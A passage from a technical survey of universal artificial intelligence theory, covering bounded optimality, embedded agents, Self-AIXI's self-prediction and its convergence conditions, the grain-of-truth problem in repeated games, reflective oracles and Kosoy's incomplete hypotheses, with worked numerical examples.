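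The universal program also needs a stopping condition. This is easy to provide if a signal marks the deadline, as the arrival of the next letter does in the mail sorter. If delay reduces utility but there is no signal, the designer has to specify what quality of result is good enough, and that threshold depends on how much utility is lost by waiting.

### Who finds the program

Somebody still has to find the bounded-optimal program, which, as with chess, may be far harder than running it.

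Russell and Subramanian have the designer choose the program. They argue that the designer should look for the best program because a designer controls an agent's program rather than its individual actions. The search happens before the agent starts work, so it uses none of the agent's time. Their mail sorter example shows that the search can take little computation when the machine's structure is simple enough.

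They also show that a designer can learn the procedures from examples. If each learned procedure is within $\varepsilon$ of the best one with the same running time, and each estimate of quality is within $\varepsilon_q$ of the truth, the finished program falls short of the best by at most

$$\varepsilon + 2\varepsilon_q .$$

With errors of 0.02 and 0.01, for example, the program loses at most 0.04. For some kinds of procedure, the number of examples needed grows only polynomially with the procedure's complexity and the accuracy required. This theorem bounds the number of examples but not the computation needed to find a procedure that fits them. The learning algorithm is also separate from the agent, and Russell and Subramanian leave open how bounded optimality applies to an agent that learns while it works.

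They accept that strict bounded optimality will probably be hard to achieve when there are more programs to choose from, and they expect the best designs to be obscure and learning to play a large part in finding them. Their reply is convincing for machines that run a short list of known procedures. For arbitrary programs, the computation moves from the agent to the designer but does not decrease.

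### Agents that run inside their environment

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) combines bounded optimality with a universal prior. The agent may use at most $t$ steps per action and $l$ bits for its code and memory together. It can rewrite its own program, as long as each new version stays within the same limits. Orseau and Ring point out that this is an uncomputable definition of a computable agent. There are finitely many programs, and any of them can run on a real machine, but finding the best one requires uncomputable values.

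This agent still runs on a computer that nothing in the environment can affect. Orseau and Ring then drop this assumption and have the agent start as a string of bits in the environment, which computes everything that happens to those bits. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes this as a more drastic departure from AIXI than other attempts to place an agent inside its world.

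One example is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to simple rules. The agent is a small square of cells containing a pattern called its heart. Utility is 1 while the heart survives and 0 afterwards. Other patterns may drift in and destroy the heart, so a good initial square might have to detect them and move out of their way.

The formal definition is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{l}} V(\pi_1) ,$$

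where $\Pi^{l}$ is the set of initial programs of at most $l$ bits. The value $V$ averages utility over everything the environment might do to the program and its surroundings. There is no time limit $t$, because the environment determines how much the agent can compute. The limit $l$ applies only at the start, so the agent can later grow by taking over more of its surroundings.

AIXI-tl and bounded optimality set limits on computation in advance. In Orseau and Ring's framework, the limits are part of the world, and the agent may be able to change them, for example by improving its own hardware. Orseau and Ring argue that, on this view, only whoever writes the initial program exercises "genuine choice".

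## Agents with a prior over their own policies

An agent can have a prior over its own policies as well as over environments. A designer who wants to forbid a policy might then give it a prior weight of zero. This works if the agent uses the prior to choose a policy, but it may not work if the agent uses the prior only to predict what it will do.

### A weight of zero

Let $\omega(\pi)$ be the prior weight on a policy $\pi$. The agent's forecast of its own next action is the average over policies, using their current weights:

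$$\zeta(a \mid h) = \sum_{\pi} \omega(\pi \mid h)\, \pi(a \mid h) .$$

After history $h$, the agent takes an action $a$ and Bayes' rule gives each policy a new weight:

$$\omega(\pi) \;\leftarrow\; \omega(\pi)\, \frac{\pi(a \mid h)}{\zeta(a \mid h)} .$$

As with weights on environments, each update multiplies the old weight by a ratio, so a weight of zero stays zero whatever the agent does or sees. Even a tiny positive weight can recover. Suppose an agent facing the two levers gives the count rule a weight of one in a million, gives the rest to tossing a fair coin, and then happens to act exactly as the count rule would. Each of these actions has probability 1 under the count rule and one half under the coin, so each pull doubles the odds in favour of the count rule. After 20 pulls, the count rule has just over half the weight.

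The ratio contains no rewards, so a policy gains weight by predicting the agent's actions, whether or not they turned out well. The update is also undefined if every policy in the class gives the action probability zero, because the rule then divides by $\zeta(a \mid h) = 0$.

### Self-AIXI

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, built an agent around such a forecast. Self-AIXI has the same mixture of environments $\xi$ as AIXI, together with the mixture $\zeta$ over its own policies. It gives each available action a score $Q_\xi^\zeta(h,a)$, which is the value of taking that action now and letting $\zeta$ pick every action from the next step on. It then takes the action with the highest score:

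$$\pi_S(h) = \arg\max_{a} Q_\xi^\zeta(h, a) .$$

AIXI scores each action by assuming that it will take the best action at every later step, so it has to work out what those later actions are. Self-AIXI maximizes only over the current action.

The agent's action then becomes data for $\zeta$, while observations and rewards update the weights on environments. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* instead hold one joint belief about their policy and environment. The agent improves in small steps. The best action scores at least as high as the average action that $\zeta$ predicted, $\zeta$ learns to predict the improved behaviour, and the next choice starts from a better forecast. Catt and colleagues compare this with AlphaZero and MuZero, game-playing programs that search for good moves and train a network to predict what the search will find. *Universal AI maximizes Variational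 Empowerment* likens it to temporal-difference learning, a standard method where an agent corrects its value estimates step by step.

### Two moves

Suppose an agent makes two moves, each left (L) or right (R), and receives a single payoff at the end. It knows the payoffs:

| First move | Payoff if it then plays L | Payoff if it then plays R |
|---|---|---|
| L | 0.5 | 1 |
| R | 0.6 | 0 |

The agent's policy class contains only LL and RL, which both play L second whatever the first move was. The agent therefore expects to play L second. This makes starting with L worth 0.5 and starting with R worth 0.6, so it plays R. On the second move, L yields 0.6 and R yields 0, so it plays L and earns 0.6. The agent could have carried out LR and earned 1, but it doesn't start with L because it expects to play L again.

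Now suppose the class also contains LR, and let $p$ be the probability that the agent gives to playing R after L. Starting with L is then worth

$$0.5(1-p) + 1 \cdot p = 0.5 + 0.5p ,$$

which is more than 0.6 once $p$ is above 0.2. The agent plays L, finds that R now pays 1 and L only 0.5, and plays R. It may have thought this unlikely beforehand, but it chooses its second move when it gets there.

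If the class again contains only LL and RL, but the payoff for RL is 0.4 instead of 0.6, the agent starts with L, expecting to play L again and earn 0.5. When the second move comes, it plays R instead and earns 1. The agent has played LR even though that policy is outside its class, because a zero weight on LR only stops the agent from expecting to play it. In a longer game, the agent would also be unable to forecast its own later actions after this move, because $\zeta$ gave R a probability of zero. To avoid this, the class has to give every action some probability.

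Self-AIXI always does at least as well as it predicts, judged by its own beliefs about the environment, because each later choice replaces a predicted action with one that scores at least as high. Its losses come from passing up good plans because it assigns a low probability to following them through.

The value of $p$ must account for the first move. Suppose the payoff for RL is again 0.6, the weights are 0.5 on RL, 0.35 on LL and 0.15 on LR, and all three policies play L after R. Playing L first would rule out RL, so $p = 0.15/0.5 = 0.3$ and the agent should start with L. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that one formula in Catt and colleagues' paper omits this update. Under that formula, RL keeps its weight even after the agent plays L, so $p$ is only 0.15 and the agent starts with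 R. They think the formula is probably a slip, because it is inconsistent with the rest of the paper. The formula would turn Self-AIXI from an evidential decision theorist, which treats its own action as evidence, into a causal one.

### Choosing a policy from the prior

Bayesian policy search uses a prior over policies to make a choice. One version multiplies each policy's prior weight by $e^{\beta V}$, where $V$ is the policy's value and $\beta$ sets how much value counts, and then adopts the policy with the largest result. A policy with zero prior weight can never win, because zero times any factor is zero. Here are the two agents in the two-move game, with $\beta = 20$ and the rest of the prior split evenly between LL and RL:

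| Payoff for RL | Prior weight on LR | Self-AIXI plays | Policy search plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | RL, earns 0.6 | RL, earns 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.001 | RL, earns 0.6 | LR, earns 1 |
| 0.4 | 0 | LR, earns 1 | LL, earns 0.5 |

Policy search compares complete policies, so it can select a good one that has very little prior weight. Self-AIXI can't do this, but it can depart from the policies in its class when a better action is available at the current step.

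If every policy in the class can run within a time budget, policy search returns a policy that stays within the budget, as Kosoy's exclusion does, though the search itself may still take a lot of computation. With Self-AIXI, the same restriction on the class does not limit the computation needed to run the agent, because the policy it follows need not be in the class.

Kim and Lee describe a related approach that uses no prior, Optimal Direct Policy Search. It tries each computable policy, or each policy in some smaller class, repeatedly in the environment. This avoids planning but takes a great many trials, and it assumes the task comes in episodes of bounded length.

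### Convergence to AIXI

Catt and colleagues' main theorem is that Self-AIXI ends up doing as well as AIXI, in the sense that

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi_S}\!\left[ V_\xi^*(h) - V_\xi^{\pi_S}(h) \right] \to 0$$

as the history $h$ grows. Here $\mu$ is the true environment, and the average is over the histories that Self-AIXI produces in it. Both values are calculated under the mixture $\xi$.

The theorem has three conditions. The class of environments must contain $\mu$. The class of policies must contain Self-AIXI's own policy $\pi_S$, which ensures that its forecasts of its own actions become accurate. The agent must also be "sensible off-policy", a condition on the actions it does not take. Let $\Delta(h)$ be the shortfall of a policy's value from the best value after history $h$. From some time on, the condition requires

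$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a \sum_e \xi(e \mid ha)\, \Delta(hae)\Big] \le (1+\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(hae)\big], \qquad 1+\alpha < \frac{1}{\gamma} .$$

The left side is the expected shortfall one step later if the agent takes whichever action makes it largest. The right side contains the expected shortfall after the action the agent actually takes. The condition allows the first shortfall to exceed the second by only about 1% at $\gamma = 0.99$, and by only 0.1% at $\gamma = 0.999$. The main theorem doesn't restate this condition, but its proof relies on an earlier theorem that assumes it. Catt and colleagues conjecture that the condition holds except in some exotic classes.

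A policy can have a high value under $\xi$ without earning a high reward in the true environment $\mu$. For Self-AIXI to match AIXI's performance in $\mu$, $\xi$ must also learn to predict what would happen if the agent switched to AIXI's policy, using only histories in which the agent followed its own policy.

Catt and colleagues also give conditions under which Self-AIXI approaches optimal performance in $\mu$. The policy class must contain a sequence of policies that approach the optimum in every environment under consideration, and after every history the self-forecast $\zeta$ must already be nearly as good as those policies. Together these conditions come close to assuming the result, and Catt and colleagues have not yet found interesting classes that satisfy them.

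### Doubting one's later choices

Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, argues that the off-policy condition "essentially assumes the conclusion". His example, suggested by Diffractor, is an agent that wants to move to another island and is an excellent swimmer, but could choose to sink once in the water. AIXI would plan to jump in and swim. An agent that predicts its later actions may doubt that it would swim, and so never jump in and find out. The two-move game has the same structure but lower stakes.

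Including the agent's own policy in the class does not solve this. When the payoff for RL is 0.6, the agent's policy is to play R and then L, though it would play R second if it had started with L. Suppose it gives this policy a weight of 0.99 and always playing L a weight of 0.01. It then predicts its actions correctly and with near certainty. But starting with L would contradict the first policy and leave only always playing L. The agent therefore expects L to be followed by L, so it starts with R and gets 0.6. Repeating the game doesn't help, because the agent never starts with L and so never sees what it would do next.

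Catt and colleagues say that Self-AIXI will still perform well if its class contains a policy close to the optimal one, and leave the analysis to future work. This can't be true without further conditions, because in the middle row of the table above, the class contains the optimal policy and the agent still earns only 0.6.

Wyeth tried to replace the off-policy condition with a clearer one, self-trust, which requires an agent to be at least $1-\delta$ certain of both its environment and its own policy. His theorem was meant to show that such an agent is close to optimal when $\delta$ is small. He has since marked the theorem as broken, because the agent can still underestimate actions it does not take. The agent with 99% certainty does this, and would make the same choice at 99.99%.

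An agent can also benefit from doubting that it will follow its own plans. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, planning to behave properly each time, because it assumes it will control its later actions. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn from experience that its plans fail there. Wyeth thinks some trade-off between trusting one's plans too much and trusting them too little may be unavoidable.

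Kim and Lee remove the off-policy condition by making the agent explore. At each step, their version of Self-AIXI takes a random action with probability $\tau$ and otherwise takes the action with the highest score. In a repeated two-move game with $\tau = 0.1$, it starts with L by chance in about one round in 20, and then nearly always plays R. As the forecast adjusts to this, $p$ rises above 0.2, and the agent then starts with L on purpose. Kim and Lee prove that such an agent eventually comes within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value in the true environment. The policy class must still contain the agent's own policy, which now includes the exploration.

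The proof doesn't bound the time until the guarantee holds, and its constants suggest that this time is very long. Kim and Lee calculate them for a closely related agent that predicts its own returns directly. For a margin of 0.1 at $\gamma = 0.99$, that agent can explore on at most one step in 10,000, since exploring more would lose too much reward. The proof has to cover plans about 390 steps long, and with two actions the agent might take each step of such a plan with a probability of only 1 in 20,000. By this argument, the guarantee holds only when the forecasting error is below $10^{-1600}$.

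Catt and colleagues deliberately chose a weaker goal than optimality in every environment. They cite a result that agents which achieve such optimality are certain to die, which is a serious objection to exploring forever when some mistakes are fatal.

### Which classes contain the agent's own policy?

The requirement that the class contain $\pi_S$ conflicts with a limit on computation. Suppose the class has the same limits as AIXI-tl above, 40 bits and a million steps per action. To calculate $\zeta$ directly, the agent has to run every program within those limits, which again takes about $10^{18}$ steps. Unless there is some shortcut, the agent's policy is far too slow to belong to its own class, so the convergence theorem does not apply. Catt and colleagues suggest that a designer could add the policy to the class by hand, but the class would then contain a policy that exceeds the limit.

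Wyeth and colleagues used reflective oracles to construct the first classes known to contain a Self-AIXI policy. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even if the program itself consults the oracle. This could lead to paradox, because a program might use the oracle to predict its own output and then produce the opposite. The oracle avoids this by answering at random in borderline cases.

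Wyeth and colleagues consider the class of all policies that some program with access to such an oracle can carry out. They prove that this class contains a mixture $\zeta$ that gives weight to every policy in the class, and a policy that maximizes $Q_\xi^\zeta$, provided that the agent may randomise between tied actions. They prove this for environment mixtures that an ordinary computer can approximate to any chosen accuracy, and for environments that may use the same oracle.

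Some of these oracles are limit computable, but the class contains every computable policy and some that are not computable, so it does not limit computing time as a time budget would. Wyeth and colleagues also leave the off-policy condition unresolved. They call it "slightly unnatural" and note that nobody has shown it to hold for any combination of policy and environment classes.

### What prediction saves

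Self-prediction removes the search through the tree of future plans. A planner must find the best action at every branch, so looking 20 pulls ahead with two levers meant evaluating more than a trillion endpoints. Self-AIXI needs only an average over futures, which it can estimate from a sample. About 6,600 simulated futures per action are enough to estimate that action's value to within 0.02 with 99% confidence, however many branches the tree has.

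The simulations can also take little compute. The value under the two mixtures is a weighted average over policy-environment pairs, so each simulation can draw one pair at random according to the current weights and run only those two programs. With two actions, 20 pulls and programs that take a million steps per pull, all the simulations together need about $5 \times 10^{11}$ steps.

Updating the weights takes much more computation. If both mixtures cover all programs of up to 40 bits, the agent has to run about $10^{12}$ policies and as many environments after every pull, which takes about $2 \times 10^{18}$ steps. This is far fewer than the $10^{30}$ or so steps that exhaustive planning would take with the same environments, but about twice as many as AIXI-tl needs to choose an action. Self-prediction therefore removes the factor for future plans but not the factor for the number of programs.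 With universal classes, both mixtures are incomputable.

Some restricted classes avoid the remaining factor. Catt and colleagues point to context tree weighting, an algorithm that calculates the average forecast of a very large family of simple predictors without running each one. They used it in a small experiment with two programs that approximate AIXI. Both learn a model of the environment by context tree weighting and choose each action by simulating 500 futures in a tree search. One continues its simulated futures with random actions. The other continues them with actions that a learned model of itself predicts. These are the average rewards per step over the last 2,000 of 10,000 steps:

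| Task | Random continuation | Self-prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4×4 grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Kuhn poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |

Self-prediction did clearly better on the first three tasks, and Catt and colleagues report no significant difference on the other two. Each figure comes from a single run. Both programs were given the same number of simulated futures but not the same amount of computation, and predicting an action takes more computation than picking one at random. Both programs still search a tree, so the experiment suggests that self-prediction can make a small search more effective, but it doesn't test whether self-prediction can replace the search.

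## When the best response lies outside the policy class

Self-AIXI's convergence theorem applies only if the agent's policy class contains its own policy. When several agents try to predict one another, each needs a class that contains the policies of all the others. This is hard to arrange because the best response to a prior over a class of policies is often a policy outside that class. If every agent chooses its best response, each may do something the others gave zero probability.

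Game theorists call this the grain-of-truth problem. A player's prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive weight, however small, to the policies the other players follow.

### Learning to play an equilibrium

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) proves that a grain of truth is enough for players to learn about one another. The players repeat the same game forever. Each knows its own payoffs, sees every action the others take, and plays a best response to its beliefs about their policies. A player doesn't need to know the others' payoffs or assume that they are rational.

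If every player's prior contains a grain of truth, the players' forecasts eventually become accurate. Their play also gets arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, which is a set of policies in which no player could do better by changing only its own policy. The second conclusion follows from the first because players who predict one another correctly and respond optimally are in equilibrium.

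The theorem needs only a slightly weaker condition called absolute continuity, which requires that any event with positive probability in the actual game also have positive probability under each player's beliefs. Sandroni (2000) later gave necessary and sufficient conditions in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Convergence to Nash Equilibrium*.

Kalai and Lehrer's own example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players either cooperate or defect, with payoffs such as these:

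| Player's action | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 4 | 1 |

For each round number, the class contains a policy that cooperates until that round, or until the other player defects if that happens sooner, and then defects forever. Another policy in the class never defects first. If a player knew that the other would first defect in round 10, its best response would be to defect from round 9, and that policy is in the class too. An uncertain player still only has to decide when to start defecting, if ever, so its best response is in the class whatever its prior. Two such players end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

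*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) points out that this class is fragile. If we add tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last action, the class no longer contains the best response. Suppose a patient player has just defected and believes the other is playing tit for tat. It should now cooperate for two rounds. The other player will defect in the first, copying the earlier defection, and cooperate in the second. No policy in the enlarged class cooperates in that second round, because they all defect immediately after the other player defects.

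Two other solutions are of little use. A class that contains only the policies of one Nash equilibrium has a grain of truth, but it leaves the players nothing to learn. The class of all policies contains every best response, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give positive weight to every policy in it.

### Nachbar's impossibility result

Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that in many repeated games, if the players' beliefs satisfy a diversity condition he called neutrality, each player chooses a policy that the other was certain it would not choose. This is an obstacle to using Kalai and Lehrer's theorem to show that rational players with sufficiently broad beliefs always reach Nash equilibrium, because the argument needs the players to learn to predict each other. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, generalised the 1997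 result.

Wyeth and colleagues summarise it as a list of four properties that no policy class can have together:

- **Learnability:** each player learns to predict the other's actions.
- **Caution and symmetry:** simple changes to a policy in the class, such as swapping the names of two actions, give another policy in the class.
- **Purity:** for every policy that randomises, the class contains a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the first gives more than some fixed probability.
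- **Consistency:** each player always has a response in the class that is within $\varepsilon$ of the best.

The result covers games that meet two conditions. First, no single action is at least as good as every other regardless of what the opponent does. Second, a player who has to reveal its action first does worse than one who sees the opponent's action before choosing. A consistent class was possible in the prisoner's dilemma because that game fails the first condition, since defecting always scores one point more than cooperating in the current round.

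Matching pennies meets both conditions. Two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins the round if the two sides are the same, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0. A player who has to show a coin first loses.

Suppose the matcher's best response to its beliefs is a policy $m$ in the class that never randomises. Caution and symmetry imply that the class also contains a policy that works out what $m$ would show and shows the opposite. Learnability implies that the matcher learns to predict an opponent who follows this policy, so it could win nearly every round. But $m$ loses every round against this opponent, so $m$ cannot be the best response. Purity extends the argument to best responses that randomise.

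*The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) argues that learnability is too strong a requirement. Play can converge to equilibrium if the players can learn to predict optimal play, even if they cannot learn to predict every policy in the class. Norman shows that a class can meet this weaker requirement in many of the games that Nachbar's result covers, including coordination games.

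### Matching pennies on a time budget

Nachbar's argument applies directly to a class defined by a time budget, although computation plays no part in it. Suppose the matcher believes its opponent is running some 40-bit program that takes at most a million steps per round, and gives all such programs equal weight. In each round, the matcher forecasts the opponent's move by averaging over the programs, then shows the side it thinks more likely.

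With this method, the matcher loses at most 40 rounds against any deterministic program in the class. Each wrong guess at least doubles the weight on the opponent's actual program, and that weight starts at $2^{-40}$, never falls, and cannot exceed 1.

Calculating the forecast directly takes about $10^{18}$ steps per round, as with AIXI-tl, so the matcher is $10^{12}$ times slower than the opponents it can predict.

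No program in the matcher's own policy class can produce the matcher's moves and leave room for one more instruction. If one could, adding an instruction to swap heads and tails would give another program in the class. A mismatcher running that program would win every round, but the matcher can lose at most 40 rounds to any deterministic program in the class.

The same reasoning applies to a mismatcher that forecasts its opponent in this way and shows the opposite side. If the two agents play each other, neither agent's prior contains a grain of truth, and the limit of 40 mistakes no longer applies.

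Raising the budget to $10^{18}$ steps does not help. The class can then include players as fast as the original matcher, but a player that averages over the new class needs about $10^{30}$ steps. Each player can predict opponents that have much less computing power than it does, but not opponents that have as much.

Leike and colleagues observe that a Bayesian agent usually needs more computational power than its environment has. AIXI is an extreme case, since its hypotheses are computable and it is not. Kosoy noted that the problem remains when the hypotheses' computation is limited, because the agent then needs more than that limit. The gap can be much smaller than $2^{40}$, as with context tree weighting. But by the swapping argument, some gap remains whenever an agent can learn to predict every policy in a class, acts on its predictions, and could be imitated in reverse by a policy in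 the same class.

Excluding policies that need too much computation, as Kosoy's rule does, solves only part of this problem. Suppose both players use the same class $C$ and give every policy in it positive weight. Each follows its best permitted policy, which belongs to $C$, so both priors contain a grain of truth. A forecast based on either prior would eventually become accurate, but neither player could act on it, because $C$ excludes the policy that calculates it. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem no longer implies that play approaches equilibrium, because it assumes that each player chooses the best response from all policies. If a permitted matcher never randomises, and its program leaves room for the extra instruction, some other permitted policy beats it in every round.

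### Closing the class with an oracle

Leike and colleagues solve the problem by making the class more powerful instead of limiting it. They give every program access to the same reflective oracle, the hypothetical device that Wyeth and colleagues used to build a class containing a Self-AIXI policy.

A query to the oracle consists of a program, an input and a number $p$. The oracle answers 1 if the program outputs 1 on that input with probability greater than $p$, and 0 if the probability is less than $p$. The program may itself query the oracle.

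The oracle avoids paradox by randomizing some of its answers. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above one half, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. Any fixed answer would be wrong, because the program would always output the opposite. The oracle therefore answers 0 or 1 with equal probability. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the definition permits any answer in that borderline case. If a program may run forever without producing an output, the oracle divides the missing probability among the possible outputs.

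A player can use one query to find its best response. Let $V(H)$ and $V(T)$ be the expected values of showing heads and tails. The player writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + V(H) - V(T)\big)$$

and asks the oracle whether this is more than one half. If heads is worth 0.7 and tails 0.3, the program outputs 1 with probability 0.7. The oracle answers 1, and the player shows heads. If the two values are exactly equal, the oracle may answer either way, and both actions are optimal. An ordinary program that estimates the values ever more closely could wait forever to find out whether they are equal.

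The average over all policies in the class is itself in the class, and so the best response to it is also in the class. A Bayesian player with a prior over this class therefore gives positive weight to other players who reason exactly as it does.

Nachbar's result does not apply to the class because the class lacks purity. All the programs that can use the oracle can be put in a list, and a policy can check in round $t$ what the $t$-th program would do and then do the opposite. Every deterministic policy in the class comes from some program on the list. In the round with that program's number, the two policies are certain to differ, so no deterministic policy in the class can imitate the first policy in every round.

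Foster and Young found another difficulty. In matching pennies, a rational player randomises only if it expects exactly the same payoff from heads and tails. Adding a small random amount, drawn from a continuous range, to the payoffs gives exact ties probability zero, so neither player randomises. The players then either fail to predict each other or ignore a chance to win. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their countable class doesn't allow arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs. They add that the oracle can create exact ties, because its treatment of programs that never halt affects the values the players calculate. This answers the objection, but it also shows that the players depend on the oracle to make them randomise at the right rate.

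### Convergence with reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues prove that when the players know the game and one another's policies, a set of mutually optimal policies exists and programs with the oracle can compute it. These policies form a Nash equilibrium even in situations that never arise.

Leike and colleagues also claimed that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to Bayesian players who know the game but not each other's policies. Wyeth and colleagues noted that this claim was unproven, and proved it. In any computable repeated game, if all players use a prior that covers the whole oracle class, their play almost surely comes within any chosen margin of a Nash equilibrium and stays there. In matching pennies, players who care mainly about the current round end up showing heads about half the time. Wyeth and colleagues consider this surprising, because a Bayesian player always has a best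 response that doesn't randomise.

Players who don't know the game may never reach equilibrium, even if their priors contain a grain of truth. In an example from Leike and colleagues, the matcher repeats heads, heads, tails, while the mismatcher always shows heads. The matcher wins two thirds of the rounds and the mismatcher one third. Either could win every round by changing its policy. But if both have dogmatic priors, under which any departure from their current policies probably ends all reward permanently, neither will change its policy.

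Leike and colleagues avoid this with Thompson sampling. The agent picks one environment at random according to its current weights, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then picks again. If every player in a computable game does this, the probability that a given player's policy is within $\varepsilon$ of a best response tends to 1. The players don't need to know at the start that other players exist.

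The players learn only about situations that arise, so their policies may be poor responses in others. Leike adds that two Thompson samplers need not learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, since permanent defection is also an equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues prove that such a player belongs to the oracle class if its prior weights sum to 1 and a program can estimate them to any chosen accuracy. Many priors based on program length do not meet these conditions. A player with such a prior seems to fall outside the class, though Wyeth and colleagues do not prove this.

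None of this limits running time, but Leike and colleagues describe a program whose answers converge to those of one reflective oracle. At stage $k$, the program has a table of provisional answers to the first $k$ queries, with each probability rounded to a multiple of $2^{-k}$. It runs the programs in those queries for $k$ steps and checks that the table is consistent with the results. If it cannot extend a table consistently, it goes back and tries another. At $k = 10$ there are about $10^{30}$ possible tables, though the search need not visit them all. The proof gives no bound on how long a particular answer takes to converge.

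### Agents that expect others to resemble them

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses reflective oracles for agents that jointly predict their own actions and their surroundings. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent. The oracle lets the agent's prior cover all computable universes and still contain a grain of truth when other agents of the same kind are present.

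Because the agent has one joint belief, its own action can be evidence about what others will do. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above, let $q$ be the probability that the other player's action matches the agent's, whichever action the agent takes. Cooperating has an expected payoff of $3q$ and defecting has $q + 4(1-q)$, so cooperating is better if $q > 2/3$. A player who treats the other's action as independent of its own always defects, even against an exact copy of itself.

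A program that describes two similar agents can use much of the same code for both, so it is shorter than one that describes two unrelated agents. A universal prior therefore gives more weight to universes that contain similar agents, and the agents need no special assumption that others resemble them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that, under such a prior, the agent's policy and its environment are always statistically dependent.

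Agents of this kind approach what *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, which isn't necessarily a Nash equilibrium. In it, each agent's policy is nearly the best response to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions relate to those of other agents. This makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because an agent may have mistaken beliefs about actions it never takes. The grain of truth still depends on a shared oracle, so this theory doesn't reduce the computation either.

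### Kosoy's objections

Kosoy regarded reflective oracles as significant progress because they show that the grain-of-truth problem is not inherently unsolvable. She doubted that they would lead to a complete solution, partly because there are many reflective oracles and the results require every agent to use the same one.

For example, in a coordination game, two players each go left or right, and both earn 1 if they go the same way. Each queries the oracle on whether the other is more likely to go left, and goes left if the answer is yes. One reflective oracle returns yes to both players, so both go left, while another returns no to both, so both go right. Both oracles are consistent, but if the players use different ones, they go opposite ways.

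Kosoy argued that a shared oracle in effect chooses an equilibrium for every possible game in advance. Real agents would have to approximate an oracle, and she saw no reason to expect them all to use the same approximation. She thought a realistic theory would include some kind of negotiation. Eight years later, Wyeth and colleagues also found it hard to justify assuming a common oracle, though they suggested the assumption might suit members of a shared culture or parts of a single mind.

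Kosoy also objected that other agents are only one example of an environment too complex for an agent to simulate, and it is unclear which physically realistic environments besides games a reflective oracle would help with. If agents needed such a special device for games, there could be AI systems that outdo humans at proving theorems and inventing technology but fail badly at dealing with other agents. Kosoy thought it more likely that one general ability covers all these cases. She suggested that this objection might be the hardest to answer.

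Her remaining objection was that reflective oracles are incomputable, while real agents have strictly limited computation. She considered this the least serious of the three objections, since someone might find bounded versions of the oracles. She also acknowledged that it was not obvious how to make her own proposal computationally feasible.

### Predicting only part of an opponent

Kosoy's alternative was incomplete hypotheses, which let an agent learn some facts about another agent without having to predict everything it does. In matching pennies, suppose the mismatcher chooses its side in odd rounds by a calculation far too demanding for the matcher to carry out, and repeats that side in even rounds. A matcher that predicts complete policies has no hypothesis that fits, but one with incomplete hypotheses can learn the rule for even rounds and leave the odd rounds open. It wins every even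 round and, by tossing a coin, half of the odd ones, for an average of 0.75. It only has to remember the last side the mismatcher showed.

The swapping argument does not lead to a contradiction here, because the matcher's guarantee depends on finding a true hypothesis under which it is assured some reward. If the matcher never randomises, an opponent that runs the matcher's program and reverses its output still wins every round, and there may be no such hypothesis against this opponent.

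When Kosoy proposed this approach, she hoped to prove that such agents eventually stop using policies that are clearly worse than some alternative and, under further assumptions, approach a Nash equilibrium. Her theorem about forecasting with incomplete models proves neither, because it covers only prediction, not action.

A later algorithm for repeated games, based on an idea of hers, comes closer. Each hypothesis is a small machine with finitely many states that specifies which actions the other players might take in each state. The agent picks at random among the hypotheses that fit its experience so far and allow the highest payoff. It follows the best policy for that hypothesis until something happens that the hypothesis rules out, and then picks again.

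If at least one of an agent's hypotheses is true, the agent's average payoff is guaranteed to reach the value of that hypothesis as the agent becomes more patient. The agents can have different hypotheses and priors, and they don't need an oracle. However, the proof assumes that an agent can always recover from a failed experiment, which excludes an opponent who cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. The agent's policy for each hypothesis also never randomises. In matching pennies against an opponent with no pattern, the guaranteed payoff is therefore 0, although tossing a coin would win half the rounds.

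There is only a conjecture about how two such agents would behave together, and it covers only hypotheses without probabilities. In the prisoner's dilemma, both would begin by defecting, on the hypothesis that the other will keep cooperating. Experience would refute such hypotheses, and the agents would gradually settle for lower payoffs. They would probably end up cooperating most of the time if their priors are similar, but permanent defection is more likely if one has far fewer ambitious hypotheses than the other. To reach an agreement, both agents must happen to try compatible hypotheses at the same time. The informal argument that they will do so assumes that each agent's number of hypotheses grows exponentially with the number of states it can use, and it does not limit the computation needed to search through them.

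## Charging for departures from a reference policy

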